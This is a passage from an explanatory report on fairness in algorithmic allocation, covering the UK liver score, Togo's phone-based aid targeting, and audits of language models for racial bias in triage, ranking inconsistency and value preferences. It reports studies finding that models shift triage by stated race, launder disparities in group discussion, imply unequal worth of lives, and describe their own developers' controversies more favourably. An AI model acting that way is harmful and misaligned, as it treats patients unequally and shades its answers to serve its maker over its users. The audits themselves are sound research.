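| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
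| Benefit counted by the score | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Total years of life gained | 30 | 12 |

The UK's liver matching algorithm can give a liver to an older patient even though a younger one would gain far more life. The algorithm counts only five years of survival, and Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that most kinds of patients are expected to survive about 4.5 of those years after a transplant. Expected survival after a transplant therefore hardly affects the ranking, so the score mostly measures need, although it is supposed to measure benefit. A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015.

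A second fault affected cancer patients. The model predicted that they would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise similar patients without cancer, possibly because the developers had estimated survival for the two groups from separate data sources. For the first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the calculation in October 2022 but kept the five-year limit.

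Younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average for a liver than patients over 60, according to NHS figures cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*. The score does not account for the whole gap, since agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* notes that younger patients already waited longer before 2018. One liver specialist told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. The score therefore did not exclude young adults completely, but these figures don't show that they got a fair share.

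There is a serious case for the scheme. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, note that it moved livers from younger to older patients, but that death rates also became equal across ages and fewer people died after a short time on the list. Someone could call that fairer if the goal is to give every patient the same chance of surviving the wait, but not if the goal is to save the most years of life.

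Even the gain in survival has been uneven. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* of October 2025. The later period includes the pandemic, which disrupted transplants.

The scheme is now due to change. In 2025, a review committee's draft report recommended a simpler score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, a way for patients to appeal, and a calculator so that people could work out their own scores. PSC Support welcomed these proposals in *NLOS* but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose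 in patients' twenties or thirties. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2024 study of age.

A need score would not automatically put younger patients first, because those who can survive longer without a transplant would still rank lower. PSC Support therefore wants the new score to include quality of life as well as the risk of death.

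### Phone records in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo set up Novissi, an emergency programme that sent cash to people's phones during the pandemic. The country had no register showing which households were poor. To extend the programme to poor rural areas, Emily Aiken and colleagues surveyed phone users about their living standards and trained a model to estimate poverty from their phone records. The programme then gave priority to the subscribers the model estimated to be poorest.

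*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, a 2022 paper in *Nature*, compared Togo's phone-based method of choosing aid recipients with other methods. The phone method left out 4% to 21% fewer of the poor than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9% to 35% more than methods that would have needed a complete social registry. The second comparison was hypothetical because Togo could not have built such a registry in time for the emergency.

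These relative changes can sound larger than they are. If a geographic method missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss between about 40 and 48. The phone method could not rank anyone without phone records, and it could miss poor people whose phone use resembled that of richer subscribers. The results come from one country during an emergency. A government with a good, up-to-date register would have less reason to use phone data.

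### Better than what?

Whether these systems are improvements depends heavily on what they replaced. Togo's model did better than rough geographic rules but would probably have done worse than a good household register. The liver scheme's success is harder to credit to its score, because the country moved from regional to national allocation at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the move to national allocation, or a better measure of need, explains the fall in deaths. In Allegheny, the new model brought Black and white clients' scores closer together, but their chances of getting into a programme also depended on the backup questionnaire and eligibility rules.

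Removing sensitive features did not make Amsterdam's system fair. In the other systems, the choice of which outcome to predict mattered most. The liver score did not count survival beyond five years, and Allegheny's first model did not predict future homelessness. Both resemble the American health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

The time taken to act on faults also varied widely. Amsterdam had decided in advance what to measure during its pilot and stopped within months of seeing the results. Allegheny took about five years to add homelessness to its score. British patients raised the problem of the five-year limit three years before the liver scheme began, and its replacement was still being prepared in late 2025.

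## Do language models rank people fairly and consistently?

Amsterdam's data scientists knew which 3,400 investigations Smart Check was trained on. A hospital that uses a large language model to sort its patients usually knows very little about the model's training data, but it can test the answers. Auditors can change a detail that should make no difference, such as a patient's race, and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask the same question again, or look for answers that contradict each other.

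### How a counterfactual audit works

To test whether race affects a model's triage decisions, auditors can take a real case, such as a 47-year-old man with a fever two days after a medical procedure, and write two versions that differ only in the patient's stated race. One begins "A 47-year-old White male presents" and the other "A 47-year-old Black male presents". They give the model each version separately and ask for a level on the Emergency Severity Index, where 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least.

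Most LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the urgency level can change even when the text does not. Auditors therefore run many cases several times and count how many changes go each way. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3's ratings of Black and White versions 1,440 times, and the level differed in 105 comparisons. Qwen3 rated the Black version more urgent in 80 of these and the White version more urgent in 25, whereas chance alone would have produced a roughly even split. The difference of 55, averaged over all 1,440 comparisons, is a gap of 0.038 levels.

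This test is much simpler than counterfactual fairness as Kusner's team defined it, because it changes only one word in the file. It therefore detects a model's reaction to a label but misses faults in the rest of the file. If doctors had recorded a Black patient's symptoms less fully, both versions of the file would have the same gaps.

Auditors can also vary several details at once. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) varied both the description of the patient and the amount of clinical detail in 100 invented cases.

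### Changing the patient's identity

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar, Shelly Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* one of the largest counterfactual audits. The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, or about six from each model for every version of a case. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) summarises the audit in *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

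The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients whom the text described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as the clinical facts warranted. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, while patients with low or middle incomes were often recommended only basic tests or none. A needless psychiatric referral may stigmatise a patient, and a disease may go undiscovered without a scan.

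In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 190 emergency cases from Boston, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and gave them to seven models. The table shows the average triage level for men in two of the racial groups. The last column gives the result of a test across all six.

| Model | White men | Black men | Significant effect of race? |
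|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.71 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.57 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 2.93 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.47 | Yes |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.88 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.90 | No |

The widest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38, two-thirds of a level more urgent than White men. Race had a statistically significant but tiny effect in Llama. Lee and colleagues' figures show no significant bias in Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini, although they write that every model showed one.

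Telling a model to reason step by step before answering narrowed many of the gaps. In GPT-4o mini, the widest gap shrank to less than a quarter of a level, though race still had a significant effect in both that model and GPT-4o. Consistent with this pattern, o3-mini, which reasons before it answers by default, had no significant bias. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not reason this way, had none either, so reasoning alone cannot explain why some models showed no significant bias.

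Step-by-step reasoning did not make triage more accurate. With plain instructions, GPT-4o chose the same triage level as the nurse in 57% of 1,000 Boston cases. When the researchers added 40 similar past cases to each request, agreement rose to 68%, about the same as a much smaller language model they had trained on 10,000 of the hospital's records. Past cases show a model how local nurses decide, but they could also pass on any bias in the nurses' decisions. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test for racial bias with these examples.

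Three Chinese models produced different results. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite and Baichuan2-turbo on 19 teaching cases. They used 32 versions of each case, one for each combination of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. The models suggested sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured patients. The gap was 1.1 points between ethnic minorities and the Han majority, and 0.8 points between low-income and high-income patients.

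Liu and colleagues interpret a referral as a possible refusal to treat someone who may not be able to pay. A referral could also help a patient find cheaper care, and the percentages alone do not show which is more likely. Most of the insurance gap came from Qwen.

Changing a patient's details also altered the diagnoses, but no group consistently did worse. In 11 of the 19 cases, at least one change moved the experts' preferred diagnosis up or down the models' lists. In one case, the models ranked acid reflux higher for women and pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung, higher for men. Unlike the models in Omar's audit, these three recommended scans about equally often at every income level.

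### Does discussion remove the bias?

Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team that discusses each case, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested whether discussion also corrects bias, using 120 real emergency cases from Boston and five models that anyone can download: Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3.

Each team had five copies of one model. Every copy first answered alone, then received answers from other copies and revised its own, twice. A last request told the model to act as the senior doctor and turn the five answers into one decision. The researchers tried four structures:

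- **Shared pool:** every copy received the answers of all the others.
- **Ring:** every copy received the answers of its two neighbours.
- **Chain:** every copy received only the answer of the copy before it.
- **Hub:** one central copy received every answer, and the others received only the central copy's.

In all 20 combinations of five models and four structures, the Black version of a case got more urgent triage on average than the White version, by between 0.019 and 0.069 levels. With three runs per combination, the gap went in this direction in 57 of the 60 runs and was exactly zero in the other three. The runs are not fully independent, because they all used the same 120 cases. Hispanic and Asian versions also got more urgent triage than White ones in nearly all the combinations.

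Discussion enlarged the gap in 12 combinations, reduced it in seven and left it unchanged in one. The average gap across all 20 was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. No structure was reliably better than the others. For example, the hub had the smallest gap for Qwen3 and the largest for Phi-4.

The case of the man with a fever shows how a team can agree and still be biased. The table gives the levels that five copies of Qwen3 chose.

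| | White version | Black version |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| After one exchange | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Team's decision | 3 | 2 |

Two of the copies that received the Black version initially chose level 3, as all the copies did for the White version. They switched to level 2 after receiving the majority's answers, so one team agreed unanimously on level 2 and the other on level 3. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, and neither discussion could reveal the difference because no copy had received both versions. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering".

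In a further test, the researchers told the copies to give reasons. The two versions ended at different levels in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations the copies wrote in those cases mentioned race.

### Which fixes worked?

| Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore race in the final step | At most about 0.02 levels, in either direction |
| Remove race from the text used in the final step | At most about 0.02 levels, in either direction |
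| Warn every copy about bias and tell it to correct for it | Larger in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Remove race from the text that every copy receives | Zero by design |
| Average the decisions for the different versions | Zero by design |
| Give each copy a different version of the patient | Zero by design in the final decision |

The changes to the final step came too late, because the five answers already contained more urgent levels for the Black version, and the model combined those numbers whether or not the text mentioned race. The warning raised the average gap from 0.044 to 0.071 levels. Wang and colleagues did not establish why, but the warning itself mentions race and stereotypes, so it may have given the label more influence.

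In the last method, each of the five copies received a different version of the patient, described as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race mentioned. The final decision cannot depend on the patient's actual race, because every patient's case is run in the same five versions. The copy with the Black version and the copy with the White version could still choose different levels on average. In the shared pool, this internal gap was 67–94% smaller than the gap between an ordinary team's decisions. The two gaps measure different things, so the percentages are only a rough guide. In the chain, where copies received just one other answer, the internal gap was wider than the ordinary team's for three of the five models.

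Leaving race out from the start achieved the same equality with less effort, and the triage levels were about as accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that using several versions could still help when the text indicates race only indirectly, but they did not test this. Lee and colleagues caution that demographic details are sometimes medically useful. The Emergency Severity Index has no explicit rules based on race or sex, so the case for removing race is stronger in triage than in, for example, the diabetes screening that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied.

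The researchers also used Qwen3 to compare male and female versions of 118 cases. With the hub structure, scan recommendations made during the discussion differed between the two versions in ten cases, each time in favour of men. This gap had gone by the final decision. An audit of the final decisions alone would have correctly shown that men and women ended up with equal care, but it would have missed the earlier gap.

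### Why more urgent care can still be unfair

The largest gap in the team experiments, 0.069 levels, came from about 360 pairs of decisions. The teams rated the Black version more urgent in 35 pairs and the White version more urgent in ten, and the rest did not differ. The teams' ordinary errors were far larger, averaging 0.7 to 1.0 levels on the 60 cases with a reference level.

Even a small gap matters when patients compete for the same beds. If two people arrive with the same symptoms and only one bed is free, their race will sometimes decide who gets it, and the other will wait longer for no medical reason. Wang and colleagues add that overestimating urgency can harm the patient who goes first, through unnecessary tests or hospital stays.

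The gap would be a poor way to compensate Black patients for the worse care they often receive, because in these experiments its size depended on the model and the structure of the team, not on whether a particular patient had been neglected. A hospital that wants to compensate for past neglect should decide openly which patients to compensate and by how much. In most of the models, the more urgent levels given to Black patients were slightly closer to the reference levels, because the models tended to underestimate urgency, but a hospital could correct that by raising the urgency of everyone's triage.

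The American cost-based score had the opposite effect because it predicted spending, which was lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. The score would have passed a counterfactual audit because race was not one of its features, so changing the race in a patient's file would not have changed the score.

The LLM audits hold the recorded illness constant and state the patient's race in the text, so they measure whether a model responds to the stated race, which the cost-based score could not do. Both kinds of bias could affect the same patient. A model might add urgency because of the word "Black" while relying on notes that understate how ill the patient is.

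Not every audit of LLMs finds an advantage for Black patients. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which models recommended better treatment for White patients than for Black patients with identical clinical details.

### Homeless households in St. Louis

A model that treated every group alike would still be useless for ranking if its order changed from one day to the next. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested for this using records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought help from homeless services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the records private, they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers.

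The researchers gave a model the questionnaire answers of two households and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce programme with long-term support. They repeated this for about 40% of all possible pairs, or roughly 97,000 comparisons for the families. They then combined the choices into a ranking with a method called Rank Centrality. In this method, an imaginary walker keeps moving from a household to one that the model preferred, and the households where the walker spends the most time rank highest.

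The researchers did all this twice with each model and compared the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| | Llama, first and second run | DeepSeek, first and second run |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household near the top of one list could easily be in the middle of the next. The rankings also barely correlated with scores from the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. For all three groups, the correlation was slightly negative for Llama and slightly positive for DeepSeek. Correlations with the city's other official score, which measures medical frailty, ranged from −0.03 to 0.16.

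Finally, the researchers checked how well each ranking matched decisions about who got intensive housing help. They paired households that got it with households that did not, and calculated how often the ranking placed the household that got help higher. A random ranking would do so 50% of the time. For single adults, the figure was about 69% for the questionnaire's score, 62% for Llama and 51–52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 57%.

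Disagreement with caseworkers is weak evidence against the models, because caseworkers can only offer the places that are free. The official scores are also an imperfect standard. The request also left unclear whether the housing should go to the household in greatest need or the one most likely to benefit. Differences between two runs of the same model are stronger evidence against it, because nothing about the households had changed.

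### Counting contradictions

In 2026 Pokharel and colleagues returned to the St. Louis records in *Can LLMs Rank?* and added emergency patients from Boston. They wanted a check that a service could make before trusting a ranking. They chose the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

T is the number of circular triples, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three choices. T_max is the largest possible number of circular triples in a group of n people, which is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd. For five people, T_max is 5 × 24/24 = 5.

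Suppose a model compares five people in every possible pair, with these results.

| Person | Preferred to | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, E | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 |
| C | A, D, E | 3 |
| D | E | 1 |
| E | Nobody | 0 |

Five people form ten different triples. In any triple without a circle, one person wins against both of the others. A person with three wins does this in three triples, so A, B and C account for nine. D and E have too few wins to account for any. That leaves one circular triple, A, B and C themselves, and

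ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

If the service had one place, these comparisons would give it no reason to choose A over B or C.

In larger groups, ζ is close to 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are circular. A judge who flips a coin for every pair makes about a quarter of all triples circular and scores about 0. Pokharel and colleagues tested versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of the triples were circular.

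ζ hardly changed as the group grew, which suggests that some of the contradictions involved people whose needs were clearly different. If the models had contradicted themselves only when two people's needs were almost equally urgent, ζ should have approached 1, because most pairs in a large group are far apart in urgency.

The second measure in the study, Kendall's τ, compares two rankings from separate runs. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Every model scored at least 0.85, so two runs put more than 92% of pairs in the same order. A person near the cut-off could still get a place in one run and lose it in the next.

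A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Llama had the fewest circular triples on every dataset, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. The researchers suggest starting with about 30 people, which takes 435 comparisons. More comparisons will not help if ζ is low, but the service should collect more if ζ is high and the rankings still change between runs.

Neither measure can show that a ranking is fair. Suppose A needs care most, followed by B, C, D and E, and that A and C live in villages while the others live in town. A judge who ranks townspeople first, and then by need within each group, will produce the order B, D, E, A, C. There are no circles, so ζ = 1, and the order is the same every time, so τ = 1. Yet A, who needs care most, comes fourth. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect perfectly consistent bias in a judge.

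A model's choices can also be consistent but contrary to local policy. Another part of *Street-Level AI* tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten pairs of households described only by forecasts of whether they would become homeless again. Each model chose consistently, but seven of the eight favoured the household at lower risk, whereas St. Louis gives priority to the most vulnerable.

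### What can training data explain?

The models in these studies range from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini and Qwen3. Even the audit of October 2026 used models released in 2024 and 2025, so its figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The results for o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest that newer models may not all have the same bias. Older and smaller models still matter, because a service that is not allowed to send clients' records to an outside company needs a model that runs on its own computers.

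A counterfactual audit gives good evidence that a label changed the output, since nothing else in the text differed. It does not show how training produced this effect. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the fault in the cost-based score by training new models to predict other outcomes. Outsiders can rarely do this with an LLM, because training one is expensive and few companies fully disclose their data.

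Liu and colleagues found this problem when they had the Chinese models invent patients for medical teaching. Men made up 79% of Ernie's invented patients with high blood pressure, compared with 42% of real patients in China. Baichuan's patients never belonged to an ethnic minority, while 20% of Qwen's patients with high blood pressure did, about twice the true share. Neither company has published enough about its training data for anyone to find out why, so it is unknown whether Baichuan's data contained few patients from minorities.

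Some faults depend heavily on how people use the model. In the 2025 St. Louis study, two runs of Llama 3 8B barely agreed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.25. In the 2026 study, the same model's runs agreed closely, with τ between 0.88 and 0.92. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain so large an increase. The model's training data was the same in both studies, but for the second the researchers rewrote the request so that it defined vulnerability, asked for a short reason and reduced the randomness of the answers.

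Lee and colleagues suggest that the racial gaps in triage may come from post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model with human or automated feedback. Attempts to stop a model from discriminating against some groups may have led it to favour them. This would fit the direction of the gaps, but so would medical texts that link being Black with higher risk. Running the same audit on copies of a model saved before and after post-training would help distinguish the two explanations. If the gap appeared only in the later copy, the original training text could not be the whole cause.

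## Whose values does a language model apply when asked what matters most?

The triage audits could compare a model's answer with a nurse's. A county health board has no such reference when it asks a model whether to spend its spare million on dementia care, suicide prevention or flood defences. Two board members who agree on how many people each option would help can still rank the options differently, because one gives more weight to deaths among the young and the other to people with nobody to look after them. Any ranking depends on such weights, and if the board has not stated them, the model applies weights from its training.

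### Where the views come from

An LLM first learns to predict text, so an opinion that is common in its training text becomes a likely answer. Which opinions are common depends on the choice of text. For example, views that people mostly express in other languages rarely appear in the English part of C4.

Next, developers adjust the model with feedback. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If most raters dislike answers that put a price on a life, the model will learn to avoid them, whatever the wider public thinks.

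Developers also write down how a model should behave. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. These include answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values as well as progressive ones. Anthropic adds standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to every conversation on its own website. Businesses that build products on the model can set different values.

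A developer's interests can also affect the answers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to describe their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. The paper also points to a tension in Anthropic's guidelines, which tell Claude to be even-handed about politics but to avoid harming Anthropic's reputation. A charity that asks a model to rank the risks of AI has reason to ask another company's model too.

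Outsiders can rarely tell how much each stage of training contributed to a model's values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable models had more similar preferences, even when they came from different companies. The researchers suspect that overlapping training text is the cause, but training on similar feedback could have the same effect.

### Comparing answers with opinion polls

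Researchers can compare a model's answers with the public's by giving it questions from opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's American polls. They recorded the probability that each of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs assigned to each answer, and compared it with the share of the public, and of 60 groups within it, who had chosen that answer.

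Their measure uses the earth mover's distance, because "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all":

alignment = 1 − distance/(N − 1), averaged over all the questions

N is the number of possible answers, and N − 1 is the greatest possible distance. Suppose 40% of the public answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all", while the model always answers "a great deal". To match the model, 30% of the public would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

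The table compares two OpenAI models. The first had learned only from internet text, while the second had also had training with human feedback.

| Alignment with people who are | davinci (text only) | text-davinci-003 (with feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

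The text-only model came closest to moderates, and the model with feedback came closest to liberals. But the model with feedback was further than the text-only model from every group, including liberals. It tended to put almost all the probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, which no large group of Americans would give him. A low score can therefore come from a loss of variety as well as from a political slant.

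On most topics, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All the models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Models that were liberal overall gave conservative answers about religion.

Two other early studies looked beyond the United States. Esin Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA (2023) from international surveys and found that a model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers. In "Which Humans?" (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that models' answers resembled those of people in rich Western societies, and that the resemblance was weaker for people in more culturally distant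 societies.

Newer models have not closed the gap between simulated and real opinions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six models by having them answer questions on eight issues as 640 invented citizens. The share choosing the first of two positions differed from the share among real people by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The average difference was 31 points for GPT-6 Sol and 30 for the much older GPT-4.1 mini.

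*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises other research in which models' answers matched human averages but varied less than people's answers do, or changed when questions were reworded in ways that do not affect people. However, models have predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that greater accuracy about individuals can make the overall estimate less accurate. Suppose each of 100 people has a 60% chance of supporting a tax. A model that predicts "support" for everyone will be right for 60 people on average but will show 100% support. If it instead predicts "support" for a random 60, it will show the expected level of support but be right for only 52 people on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

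A model's own answer is also different from its estimate of what the public thinks. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) asked models to estimate the percentage of a group that chose each option, using questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and other surveys. A model could do this well and still give an unusual answer when asked for its own priorities.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

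Polls rarely ask people to trade one group's lives against another's. Mazeika and colleagues tested language models on such choices. They gave each model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any preference for a letter.

From thousands of such choices they fitted a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours an outcome. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

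P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the gap into a probability, which is 50% for a gap of zero and close to 100% for a large one. Across 500 varied outcomes, these numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Fewer than 1% of triples were circular in the largest models, compared with 2% to 5% in the small models that ranked homeless households and emergency patients.

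To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people from a country were saved and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving N people = a × ln N + b

The exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose combined utility equals that of one person from another. In an invented example, the coefficient a on ln N is 0.5 for both countries, and the Japanese utility curve is 1.15 higher than the American one. Saving N Americans then has the same utility as saving one Japanese person when 0.5 × ln N = 1.15, so N is about 10. If the two utilities each have a variance of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 87% of the time.

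Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in Pakistan were worth more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States. The choices also implied that one atheist was worth about ten Christians. The model may deny these preferences when asked about them directly.

The rates are less precise than they look, because the logarithm magnifies small errors. In the example, a gap of 0.95 would give a rate of about 7, and a gap of 1.35 would give a rate of about 15.

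The researchers repeated their wider set of comparisons in seven languages, with typing errors, with other labels for the options, and in the middle of long software tasks. The utilities hardly changed, but every version required the model to choose an option.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently rated lives in different countries as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked the countries on a four-point scale without one. The ranking may therefore be a tie-break that appears only when a model cannot answer "equal". Mazeika and colleagues had similarly noticed that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" whatever the order of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "B".

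Even so, a tie-break can matter. When an aid agency asks for a ranked list of ten countries, there is no neutral option, just as there is none when a hospital has one free bed. The agency could avoid the problem by allowing ties and settling them by lot.

It is less clear whether the fitted preferences affect anything else a model does. In open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted new utilities for other models and tested whether those models produced better work when the work served an outcome they had favoured. Blind comparisons of 8,400 pairs of outputs showed no such effect. The preferences also differed between models. Saving 1,000 Christians was among the highest-rated outcomes for one model, and saving 1,000 Hindus for another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*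 (2026) adds that measured preferences change with the setting where a model is deployed, so an agency would have to test the system it actually uses.

### How developers test for political bias

Developers have concentrated on party politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from angry liberal to angry conservative. OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason.

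Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had bias scores of up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how rarely people ask about politics. If one answer in 200 concerned politics, up to 2% of the political answers could be biased.

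Anthropic's November 2025 test uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending a Republican one. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. The test covers 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
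| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic acknowledges that these settings can change the scores considerably, so the gap between GPT-5 and Claude may partly reflect the missing instructions. The choice of grader probably mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. But two models can agree because they share a bias. The test mainly covers American politics and includes only the first answer in a conversation.

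Independent researchers have since tested models in other languages and with human raters. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria in several languages and found that a model's neutrality changed with the language of the request. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) replaced the automated grader with 7,434 people, who gave 208,152 ratings of answers to questions from Reddit users. It defined a model as neutral if people on both sides approved of its answers about equally. Every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives.

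This agrees with earlier work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors. Harrison (2025) reports for Stanford's business school that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models, that many of the models could give more neutral answers when asked to, and that more people trusted those answers.

Approval also has weaknesses as a standard. If supporters of one party are more likely to believe something false, a correct answer will please them less and the model will seem biased. Raters also judge one answer at a time, so they cannot see whether the model would have made an equally good case for the other side.

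None of these tests measures priorities directly. A model could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax and still put climate change at the top of every list of problems.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of 23 July 2025, allows US federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires "nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can meet this condition by disclosing its system prompt or guidelines.

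The disclosure rule is practical because it lets a developer make value judgements as long as users can see them. The definition of dogma is harder to apply. The order's only named example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines as including the distortion of facts about race or sex. It cites a model that changed the race of historical figures in images, which few people would defend as accurate. But it also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts, and researchers study both with evidence. Suppose an agency asks why Black patients in the 2019 health study got less care than equally ill White patients. A truthful answer has to consider discrimination as one possible cause, but a vendor cannot tell from the order whether raising it unprompted would count as dogma.

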